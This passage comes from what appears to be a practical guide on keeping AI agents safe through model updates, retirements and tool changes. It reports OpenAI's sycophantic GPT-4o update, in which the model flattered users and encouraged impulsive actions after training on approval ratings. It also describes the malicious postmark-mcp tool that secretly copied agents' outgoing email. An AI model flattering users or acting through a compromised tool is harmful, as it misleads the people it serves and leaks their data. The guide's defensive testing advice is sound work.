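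He also criticises the agencies' list of what to monitor, which covers the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. He would add the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act on other systems, because those systems keep logs that the agent doesn't write. The omission may be smaller than he suggests, since ExecutiveGov notes that the document refers readers to separate federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. But he is right about the evidence for a company that rents its agent from a supplier, because the supplier holds the record of what the agent attempted, while the record of what changed is in the company's own systems.

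Some of his advice would fit easily into a runbook. A company can keep access logs for longer than 90 days, include in each supplier's contract a duty to notify the company, and publish an address for security reports. The address is useful because Anthropic couldn't at first reach one of its three affected organisations. He also recommends replaying an incident against the company's own monitors before turning a supplier's agent back on, even if the supplier says it has fixed the model.

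The practices' likely effect is less clear. Antipov observed that they combine existing methods into a checklist and contain no fundamentally new ones. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect courts and insurers to use them as a benchmark for reasonable care. They also warn that preserving so much evidence may conflict with a company's privacy obligations, and advise resolving the conflict before an incident. Congress may add firmer duties. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report a security incident within 72 hours. If that deadline ran from discovery, it would not address slow detection, such as the 72 days Anthropic took to find the false tip.

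### What NIST plans next

NIST Internal Report 8621 covers AI incidents more broadly, including failures of agents already in service. It summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that works through several tools and services, and that suppliers often control the records investigators need. They wanted contracts to cover notification, audits and access to evidence.

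The largest planned change is to SP 800-61, NIST's main guidance on responding to cyber incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two parts: Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Part B would matter more to most teams with an agent, because a refund agent can pay the wrong customers without any security breach.

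NIST also plans guidance on the AI supply chain and on incidents involving autonomous agents. It will examine how its advice on logs and information sharing needs to change. A group within its AI consortium, which already commented on the October practices, will discuss how to monitor and contain highly capable agents.

None of this work has a deadline. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides for the May workshop, lists the earlier revisions of SP 800-61. The two most recent appeared in 2012 and 2025.

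## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before restarting an agent, a laboratory that follows the federal practices compares each component with the version it approved. A company that uses a supplier's model can't always do this, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new model had passed OpenAI's review, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

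OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had expected a fairly subtle change, so it made no special announcement, and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes.

### Training changes that looked harmless separately

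In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

The feedback change affected reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, each answer gets several scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

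To see how this can happen, suppose training compares an honest answer with a flattering one and scores each answer by a weighted average of a main score and a user-approval score.

| Answer | Main score | User approval | Combined, 100% main | Combined, 80% main | Combined, 60% main |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

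If two changes each move 20% of the weight to user approval, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one when staff test either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when both changes are in place.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The combination of changes also can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch.

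### What the review found

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
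| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The staff who tried the model didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

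OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped every update when a few testers disliked the tone would release very little. But the good results were weak evidence against the testers' concern. They would probably have looked the same if the concern was justified, since the offline tests didn't measure sycophancy and users may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them. Someone who has to sign off under similar conditions can ask whether the same is true of their own results.

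### Four days to a rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback to the previous GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

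This order, a quick change to the instructions followed by a slower return to an already tested version, suits many runbooks. It worked because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could send all of ChatGPT's traffic back to it.

A company using a supplier's model needs its own way to stop the agent while the supplier rolls back an update. The refund shop loses $27 a minute in its planning failure, so it would lose $38,880 during a 24-hour rollback alone. The emergency switch from the worked tabletop doesn't depend on the supplier and limits the loss from the same failure to $945.

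### New launch rules

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned these changes:

- tests for sycophancy in the launch process
- an early trial, in some cases, for users who volunteer to give feedback
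- more weight for hands-on testing
- announcements of even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The first promise is the hardest to verify, since outsiders seldom hear about a launch that a company blocked. The last can be checked against the public record. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices, includes one from 29 October 2026 about an update that made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. OpenAI did announce this small change of style, but it was still correcting flattery 18 months after the GPT-4o update.

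Even with better launch rules at OpenAI, an update can improve a model for most users and still make one deployer's agent worse. OpenAI tests whether a model suits its many users, but it can't test whether an agent at one shop still refunds the right customers, because it doesn't have the shop's instructions, tools or old tickets.

### Changes behind the same name

A team that uses a model through an API can request it by an alias or a dated name. For example, the alias `gpt-5.6` points to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. A dated name such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` refers to a single version, or snapshot, and using one is called "pinning". The last dated version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's current list of retirements is from November 2024, so a developer who had pinned it shouldn't have received the April 2025 update.

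People who use a model through a finished product have less control. These are four updates that OpenAI made without changing the model's name:

| Date | Model | Change | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | More flattery and agreement, unintentionally | ChatGPT users |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" | Users of that model |
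| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer long lists, and no more canvas, a side panel for editing | ChatGPT users; the new style also reached the API |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Shorter, less flattering answers | Users on the Free and Go plans, and people who aren't signed in |

The October change also reached paying customers on the Plus and Pro plans, but only in the fallback model that ChatGPT switches to after they reach their message limit. Their main GPT-6 model did not change. A tester with a paid account could therefore approve "GPT-6" and later be switched to the changed fallback. If a runbook relies on such a product, the sign-off record needs to include the plan and the fallback as well as the model's name.

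The May update changed ChatGPT's style and removed a feature. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT would now handle writing and coding in special blocks within the conversation, while paying users could still open canvas through older models for a limited time. A team whose staff edited replies in canvas as part of a manual procedure would have had to rewrite that procedure.

Pinning protects a team from such surprises, but it also blocks improvements. A customer pinned to a sycophantic version would have kept it after OpenAI's rollback, while a customer using an alias would have got the better model back automatically. A sensible compromise is to pin the model in service and regularly test the newest version alongside it.

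### Notice periods

A pinned version lasts until its supplier retires it. OpenAI normally gives these minimum periods between the notice and the shutdown of a model in its API, though it can act faster for safety or legal reasons:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Specialised versions and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: notice on 10 November 2026, shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
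| Preview models | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: notice on 5 November 2026, shutdown on 1 February 2027 |

The periods in the list don't always match the policy. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. A team should plan around the date in the notice rather than assume it will have six months.

Notices can be ambiguous too. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether the GPT-5 mini alias would keep working, because the shutdown notice named only the dated version. OpenAI's current list names both, so the alias will shut down at the same time as the dated version instead of moving to a newer model. The notice the developer quoted gave the shutdown date as 10 December, but the list gives 11 December, so a team should prepare for the earlier date.

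Training a custom version of a model doesn't avoid the shutdown, because fine-tuned models stop working when the model they were built on is shut down. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4.1. A team that wants to use the platform to replace a customised GPT-4.1 has to start the job before 6 January.

Other companies that resell models set their own dates for retiring them. The data platform Snowflake planned to withdraw Claude Opus 4 and two OpenAI models on 1 May 2026, and warned that any request naming one of them after that date would fail (*Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*).

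A silent model replacement can be worse for a signed runbook than a failed request, because people notice the failure. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models, which customers had not necessarily tested. Teams should find out whether requests will fail or move to another model when theirs is removed, because a failure calls for an outage procedure and a replacement calls for an alarm when the model changes.

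Part of this is easy to automate. OpenAI's API can return a shutdown date for each model, so a script could check every model in the runbook daily, including the fallback and the rollback target, and alert the agent's owner 90 days before the earliest date. However, the date field is optional, and a model may disappear from a product such as Codex while it is still available in the API.

### GPT-5.5 leaves Codex

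OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and that May OpenAI's *Codex Models* recommended it for most tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. On 14 October, less than six months after the release, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from Codex for people who signed in with a ChatGPT plan. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI directed Codex users to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Developers could still use GPT-5.5 through the API.

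Suppose a team had signed a runbook in June that named GPT-5.5 as its model and GPT-5.4 as its rollback target. On 31 July, OpenAI announced in its Codex release notes that GPT-5.4 would be removed from Codex for these users on 31 August. From then on, the rollback step would have failed, even though the team's agent was running as before. GPT-5.5 was also removed six weeks later.

The July notice gave users a month and listed where to look for the old name: workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. A scheduled task that runs once a quarter could keep the old name for weeks after everything else has switched, then fail at night while its author is asleep.

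Switching from a ChatGPT plan to an API key would have kept GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 available for longer. But it would have changed the credential that staff must revoke to stop the agent, so the runbook would have needed an edit either way.

In May, Codex selected a recommended model for users whose configuration file didn't name one, so their agent could change whenever OpenAI changed its recommendation. Users couldn't change the default model for tasks that Codex ran in OpenAI's cloud, where GPT-5.3-Codex was available but GPT-5.5 wasn't. A developer who tested a task in Codex on a laptop with GPT-5.5 and then sent it to the cloud would have run it on a different model.

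### How versions differ inside the same agent

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

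Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, objected that this confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. They also criticised the tests. The first test used only prime numbers. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't, so neither was really working out whether the number was prime. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running directly even when the code was correct.

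The objection is sound, but a deployer can't ignore a change just because the model's ability is intact. If a harness passes the model's output straight to another program, formatting marks can cause as complete a failure as bad code would. The distinction does affect the repair, because a team can remove formatting marks with a line of code but may have to replace a model that has become worse at programming.

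Newer evidence on cost comes from Codex, where OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 needs significantly fewer tokens, the pieces of text by which suppliers measure use, than GPT-5.4 for the same tasks. It also produces each token at the same speed. The Decoder reported that API costs still rise by about 20% after allowing for the lower use. These are general figures, partly from the company selling the model, and an individual team's tasks could cost less or more. But they show that cost can rise while token use falls, so a team that monitored only tokens would wrongly think the new version was saving money.

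The experiment by Liu and colleagues is relevant again for tool-call errors, because it kept the task the same and changed the model. A misleading description often led GPT-5.6 Luna to retry with the wrong key, but not the other two GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI recommended Luna to Codex users as the replacement for GPT-5.4 mini. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 mini would have done better, so it isn't evidence that the recommended change makes agents worse, but it is a good reason to test retries before accepting the recommendation.

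Versions can also differ in how often they do harm, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and two newer models showed, and in refusals and instruction following. In its notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats. That may please someone asking about a recipe, but if an agent is supposed to stop when a request looks suspicious, the team would have to check that the model hadn't also become less cautious about those requests.

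### Which runbook lines become wrong

| Line in the runbook | How a new model can make it wrong |
|---|---|
| Alert threshold | If costs rise by 20%, an alarm set at 15% above normal spending goes off on the first day, and staff may learn to ignore it |
| Action rate | The agent works faster or approves more requests, so a failure costs more per minute |
| Signs of failure | A monitor that looks for a certain phrase stops working when the model expresses itself differently |
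| Fallback instructions | Staff who take over half-finished tickets rely on notes that a more concise model no longer writes |
| Rollback target | The supplier has retired the version that the runbook says to restore |

The action rate is the easiest to overlook, because a more productive agent looks like good news. Suppose the refund shop's new model issues 300 refunds an hour instead of 120, and everything else in the planning failure stays the same. The exposure formula then gives:

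> 300 × 0.30 × $45 × 35/60 hours = about $2,360

The result was $945 with the old model, within the $1,000 limit the payments manager had accepted. The page she signed could remain unchanged while the agent went over twice that limit.

A faster agent would also set off the returns check sooner, because the check counts refunds, not minutes. But the sign-off still wouldn't be valid. Even if the alarm came instantly, the engineer would need the other 25 minutes from the drill to respond, confirm the failure and stop the tool, which would cost almost $1,690. To stay below $1,000, the whole process would have to take less than 15 minutes.

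The estimate may still be too low. If the extra 180 refunds an hour went to people who weren't owed them, at least 60% of refunds would be wrong and the exposure would be $4,725 or more. A model that agrees with customers too readily could fail this way. The shop's record becomes invalid at 127 refunds an hour, but someone has to compare that number with the live rate. A cap in the payments tool is more dependable because it applies to any model.

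### How many test runs are enough

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, delays and costs. For an agent, the team should also compare the tool calls, because two versions can send a customer the same reply while only one issues a refund.

The number of runs depends on how small a deterioration the team wants to detect. Suppose the old version completes 95% of tasks correctly and the team wants to know if the new one manages only 90%. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions, and detects a real fall of this size in 80%. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of runs for each version is:

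> n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.95 and 0.90, the result is about 435 runs per version, or 870 in total. Smaller differences need far more:

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| From 95% to 85% | About 140 |
| From 95% to 90% | About 435 |
| From 95% to 93% | About 2,200 |

The refund shop kept results for 200 old tickets. With 200 runs per version, this test would miss a fall from 95% to 90% slightly more than half the time. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the new model was safe to use.

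The shop would need fewer tickets if it gave both versions the same ones and counted where the results differ. If the new version failed on 7% of tickets that the old one handled correctly, and succeeded on 2% that the old one got wrong, about 280 tickets would be enough. The size of the reduction depends on how often the versions disagree. Running one ticket 20 times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies on that ticket, but it doesn't replace running 20 different tickets.

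If a team compares two equally good versions on ten unrelated measures, each at the 5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. It can reduce that chance by deciding beforehand which results would block the change, such as wrong refunds and duplicated calls, and treating the rest as reasons to look more closely.

An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate near 1%, because an agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of passing all 300. At the refund shop's normal volume of 2,880 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 29 wrong refunds a day, costing roughly $1,300. The returns check would seldom detect so few. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even then the result applies only to the kinds of ticket included in the test.

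A larger A/B test would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely, and approval was part of what misled the company. A test aimed at the suspected fault can be much smaller. For example, the refund shop could write tickets in which customers argue persuasively but wrongly that it owes them money. If the old model gives in on 2% of these tickets and the new one on 10%, about 140 tickets per version would usually be enough to detect the change, which might barely show up in a broad set of ordinary tickets.

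The team also has to run the old version before its supplier retires it, or it will have nothing to compare the new version with. Ideally, the team runs it at sign-off and stores the complete outputs somewhere the team controls. OpenAI's dashboard for such tests is already read-only and shuts down on 30 November 2026.

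## When a tool changes under the agent

A team that pins its model can still end up with a different agent, because the agent's tools can change too. In September 2025, an email tool called postmark-mcp began secretly sending an outsider copies of the messages agents sent through it. The tool, which a developer had published on the public software registry npm, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The "mcp" stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

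The security company Koi, which discovered the change, reported that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied outgoing emails to an address belonging to the developer. Koi warned that a tool can behave well for months before it turns malicious, but this one did so about two days after its first release. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September.

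Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the tool and that it copied between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi based this on 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use. ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads in total, but one organisation can download a package many times, so the number of victims could be much smaller.

Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own tool on npm before the incident. According to Koi, the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code from another site and published it under the same name. A team that asked Postmark where to find its official tool would have avoided the fake one, but asking wouldn't protect a team from a harmful new release by a genuine supplier.

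### Why one approval didn't cover the next release

Suppose an engineer read the code of "postmark-mcp" version 1.0.15, found nothing wrong and approved it. If the agent's start-up command fetches the newest version from npm, the next restart could install 1.0.16. The approval would still be on file even though nobody had read the new code.

The agent had no way to notice the blind copy. Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18, in which the tool for sending email declares eight fields, such as the recipient and the subject, but none for blind copies. After sending, the tool returns "Email sent successfully!" and the recipient's address, but not the hidden one.

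Even the version numbers were unreliable. The package file that Snyk reproduced for version 1.0.18 gives the number as 1.0.14, and the program reports its version to agents as 1.0.0. A sign-off record should therefore contain the version number from the registry and a hash of the package's files, which is a short fingerprint computed from their contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the team allows only the recorded version and hash, a new release can't install automatically.

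A team that waited two weeks before adopting any new release would also have avoided version 1.0.16. Snyk found that the package was no longer on npm by 25 September, eight days after the harmful release. But waiting delays security fixes, so the team would need a faster route for those.

Removing the package from npm didn't stop the copies people had already installed. A runbook for a harmful tool therefore needs steps to uninstall it from every machine, search the email logs for blind copies, and replace any passwords or keys that staff or agents sent by email.

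### A shutdown with a year's notice

An openly announced change can also catch teams unprepared. OpenAI's Assistants API stored an agent's model choice, instructions and tool declarations on OpenAI's servers. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would shut the service down on 26 August 2026. The service was more than a tool because it ran part of the agent's harness, but a supplier can remove a tool's interface in the same way.

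The day after the Assistants API was shut down, a developer asked for help in *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026). Their company's help bot had stopped working. A former colleague had written its instructions in OpenAI's dashboard years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy. Every attempt to retrieve them returned an error. OpenAI's documentation chatbot wrongly said they were still available, and the developer lost more time disproving it.

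Another developer in the discussion had known about the shutdown but not that their own company used the service. They found the missing information in records they had been sending to a separate logging service. They argued that OpenAI should have made the API fail a week early while keeping the data. A team can run a similar rehearsal by blocking the old interface on its own network for an hour, some weeks before the deadline, to see what breaks and therefore still depends on it.

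Some teams that migrated early have to migrate again. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* suggested turning each assistant into a "prompt object", which OpenAI also stores. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced that prompt objects would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI now tells developers to move the prompt text into their own application code, which also leaves them with a copy.

The shutdown also affected companies that bought the service indirectly. OpenWidget, which supplies chat assistants for websites, decided not to support OpenAI's replacement. It told customers in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) that it would switch off the integration on 25 August, a day before OpenAI's deadline, and that they would lose access to their assistants' chat history. A team that rents its agent can ask the supplier which outside interfaces the agent relies on and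 when each is due to end.

### How an agent learns about its tools

A language model knows a tool only through text. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called an MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the harness asks for them. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name, a description and the fields it accepts.
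3. The harness gives the definitions to the model, which chooses a tool and fills in the fields.
4. The client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model.

In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a tool called `get_weather` has a `location` field described as "City name or zip code". A model that reads this will send a city name or a zip code. If the server later accepts only zip codes but the description stays the same, the model will probably keep sending city names.

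A server can send a notice when its list of tools changes, and the client then fetches the list again. Since the 28 July 2026 revision, the server may send this notice only to clients that have asked for it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server replies to such a request with a list of the notices it will send, which can leave this one out. If a client loses its connection to a server on the same machine, it has to ask for the notice again.

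The client may also keep using an old tool list. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to state how long a list stays fresh, so that clients can store it and ask less often. Some clients have ignored change notices. In *MCP*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that Cursor's command-line version didn't fetch new tools until the session restarted. To avoid relying on notices, a team can have the harness fetch the list on a schedule and log what it receives.

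A change notice wouldn't have exposed postmark-mcp, because its list of tools hadn't changed. The protocol's new deprecation policy wouldn't help with such changes either. It promises at least twelve months before a feature is removed, but only for features of the protocol itself, not for the tools that suppliers offer through it.

### How changes show themselves

What staff see after a change depends on what the supplier altered. The refund agent from the worked tabletop could meet any of these changes:

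| Kind of change | Example | What staff would see |
|---|---|---|
| It causes errors | The provider removes a field that the agent fills in | Refused calls, then an error-rate alarm |
| It succeeds with the wrong result | The refund amount changes from cents to dollars | Successful calls and a normal dashboard |
| It widens a permission | The refund key can now also send payments to suppliers | Nothing, until someone uses the new permission |
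| It alters the description | "Refunds an order" becomes "Resolves complaints about an order" | More refunds, all of them technically valid |

A removed field is the easiest of these to handle. The shop's existing outage trigger would fire, and the night shift would process refunds by hand. Customers would wait longer, but the shop wouldn't pay anyone by mistake.

A key can gain permissions without changing. The provider might add a new function to the key's role, which would leave the shop in much the same position as PocketOS with its domain token. To catch this, the shop can regularly retry a harmless action that the key shouldn't allow.

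Changing a tool's description can change the model's choices even if the tool's code stays the same. A tool's definition can also include annotations, the supplier's own labels for how the tool behaves. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must not trust annotations unless they come from a server the client trusts. If a harness skips human approval for every tool labelled "read-only", a supplier can remove the approval step for a tool by changing its label.

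### Studies of agents facing changed tools

Experiments suggest that ordinary software can catch most failures caused by renaming. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested the effects of renamed fields, descriptions whose examples still used the old names, and extra tools that could distract the model. A validator, a program that checks each call against the tool's current definition, could detect 20 of 22 resulting failures in one set of tests and all 45 in another. A repair step could then correct failed calls without retraining the model.

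All these changes left the tools' meaning intact. A validator would not catch a change from cents to dollars, because 4500 is valid in either unit.

When a tool change produces wrong but plausible values, a validator can miss it, and the agent is unlikely to report it either. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan that deliberately introduced faults into tools. Agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

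How a model was trained may also affect how it handles a changed tool. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate examples of tool use with models trained by reinforcement learning. After a tool changed, the models trained by imitation tended to keep calling the old one. Those trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new tool, but in some cases they also made the old call. A shop that has trained a custom model on its past tickets has particular reason to test it after a tool changes.

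*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with memory may save successful tool calls and reuse them after the tool's interface has changed. Developers rarely record which version of the tool a saved call belongs to. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists adaptation under these conditions as untested, so it isn't known how often outdated calls cause failures. Until this is known, a team can delete the saved calls for any tool that changes.

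### When 4500 means $4,500

Suppose the refund shop's payments provider changes the `amount` field from cents to dollars but leaves its description as "Refund amount". To refund $45, the agent sends 4500 as before, and the customer receives $4,500. The shop overpays by $4,455. In the 35 minutes that containment took in the drill, the agent issues 70 refunds:

> 70 × ($4,500 − $45) = $311,850

The payments manager had accepted a loss of $1,000, and the first refund alone exceeds that more than four times over.

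The estimate of 35 minutes is also too low, because it includes ten minutes for the returns check to trigger an alert. That check looks for a matching return, cancellation or lost-parcel report, and these refunds all have one, so it would not trigger an alert. If the change took effect at 23:00 and the payments manager discovered it at 09:00, the agent would have issued 1,200 refunds and overpaid $5,346,000, although the account would probably run out of money first.

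The $150 limit in the sign-off record might not help. If the engineers had programmed it as 15000 in the same field, it would now allow refunds of up to $15,000. A provider with a refund cap like Adyen's would block nearly all of the overpayments, so the shop would have an outage instead of a huge loss. If its provider has no such cap, the shop needs a dollar limit that doesn't depend on the tool's units, for example in the provider's account settings.

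The shop also needs an alarm that compares the amount paid with the amount owed. The provider's record of money leaving the account is a better source for the amount paid than the tool's reply, which might just repeat the number 4500.

### Checks and what they miss

No single check would catch every kind of change.

| Check | What the refund shop does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hashes | Stores a hash of each tool definition at sign-off and compares it with the current one | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
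| Contract tests | Sends fixed requests to the provider's test system and checks the replies | Differences between the test system and the live one, and effects the replies don't mention |
| Test transactions | Refunds $1 to its own card and checks how much arrives | Changes after the test, or in functions it didn't use |
| Fault injection | Makes a test copy of the tool fail or return wrong values | Changes at the real provider, and faults nobody imagined |
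| Runbook comparison | Looks up the runbook's tool names and commands in the live tool list | A command that still exists but does something different |

A hash of the definitions can also give a misleading sense of which changes are serious. The following table shows what could happen to a $45 refund:

| What the provider changes | Number the agent sends | What the customer gets | Does the hash change? |
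|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behaviour | 4500 | $4,500 | No |
| The behaviour and the description | 45, if the model follows the new description | $45 | Yes |
| Only the description | 45, if the model follows the new description | $0.45 | Yes |

The hash would reveal the two cheaper changes and miss the expensive one. It is still worth recording, since it takes almost no effort and also catches altered descriptions. The shop should hash the exact text that the model receives, with a separate hash for each definition so that an alert names the tool that changed. It can also hash the code of any tool it runs on its own machines, which would have exposed the new release of postmark-mcp. It can't do that for a tool that runs on the supplier's servers.

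A contract test that sends 4500 and checks for the reply "succeeded, 4500" would pass before and after the change to dollars, so the shop should check the effect somewhere else, such as the balance of the test account. A contract test could also confirm that the provider still refuses a second refund on the same order, one of the protections the shop added after its tabletop.

A test transaction is the most direct way to find a changed unit. The shop sends the number 100 to refund $1 to its own card, and if $100 arrives, the unit has changed. The extra $99 stays with the shop. But if the shop tests hourly, a change just after one test could affect 120 refunds before the next and cost $534,600. The test is most useful just before the shop switches to a new version of the interface. Between tests, the shop has to rely on the dollar limit.

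For an email tool, the equivalent is to send a message to a test inbox. Looking only at the inbox would not have exposed postmark-mcp, since a recipient can't see blind copies. Staff would have had to check Postmark's delivery log and test every way of sending. In the code that Snyk published, the tool for individually written emails adds the hidden address, but the tool for template emails doesn't.

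Fault injection tests the people and alarms around the agent. The shop could make its test copy of the payments tool multiply every refund by 100 and see who notices. Without losing any money, it would learn that the returns check doesn't raise an alert. It could also inject timeouts, missing fields and extra permissions, and have the on-call engineer respond to each using only the runbook.

Few developers appear to test agents in this way. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report on a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, performance, resilience and privacy. Most of those tests concerned security, so less than 4% of all tests covered the other requirements of this kind, including resilience to timeouts and changed interfaces. Companies' private projects may be better tested.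 Huo and colleagues partly blame agent-building frameworks, which seldom let developers inject faults.

Replaying old tickets can show whether a changed tool leads the model to act differently. In *The Support Runbook Your Humans Wrote*, Pan recommends replaying 20 to 50 tickets after every change and comparing the agent's tool calls with what experienced staff did. He says this is enough to catch most regressions, but doesn't give evidence. If a change affects 5% of tickets, a random set of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one affected ticket, and a set of 50 has about a 92% chance. The shop already keeps 200 old tickets. It must replay them against the current tool in a test system, because tool replies saved before the change would show how the old version behaved.

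Pan also proposes a script that compares the tool names and fields in a runbook with the live tool list, both when someone edits the runbook and on a schedule. He intends it for procedures that agents follow, but it is at least as useful for the runbook that people follow when the agent fails. Suppose the shop's emergency switch works by blocking a tool named `issue_refund`, and the provider renames that tool `create_refund`. The agent reads the new name and keeps issuing refunds, even after an engineer uses the switch, because the switch blocks a tool that no longer exists. The script would find the outdated name before anyone needed the switch. The shop would still have to use the corrected switch in a drill to confirm that refunds stop.

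## Which changes need a new signature

The refund shop's sign-off record stops being valid when anyone changes the agent's instructions, harness, tools or permissions. Read literally, this rule would require four people to sign again after an engineer corrects a spelling mistake. If the shop exempts small changes, somebody has to decide which changes are small, and a serious change can look small, such as a payments provider's switch from cents to dollars.

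There are at least three published answers to this problem. Amazon Web Services sorts changes by risk, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes in advance, and the European Union asks whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment.

### AWS's approval tiers

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* divides changes to an agent into three tiers:

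| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minor wording in the instructions, logging settings | Automated tests |
| Medium risk | New tool integrations, restructured instructions, model settings | Automated tests and a colleague's review |
| High risk | A different model, more autonomy, new categories of tool, changed safeguards | Automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

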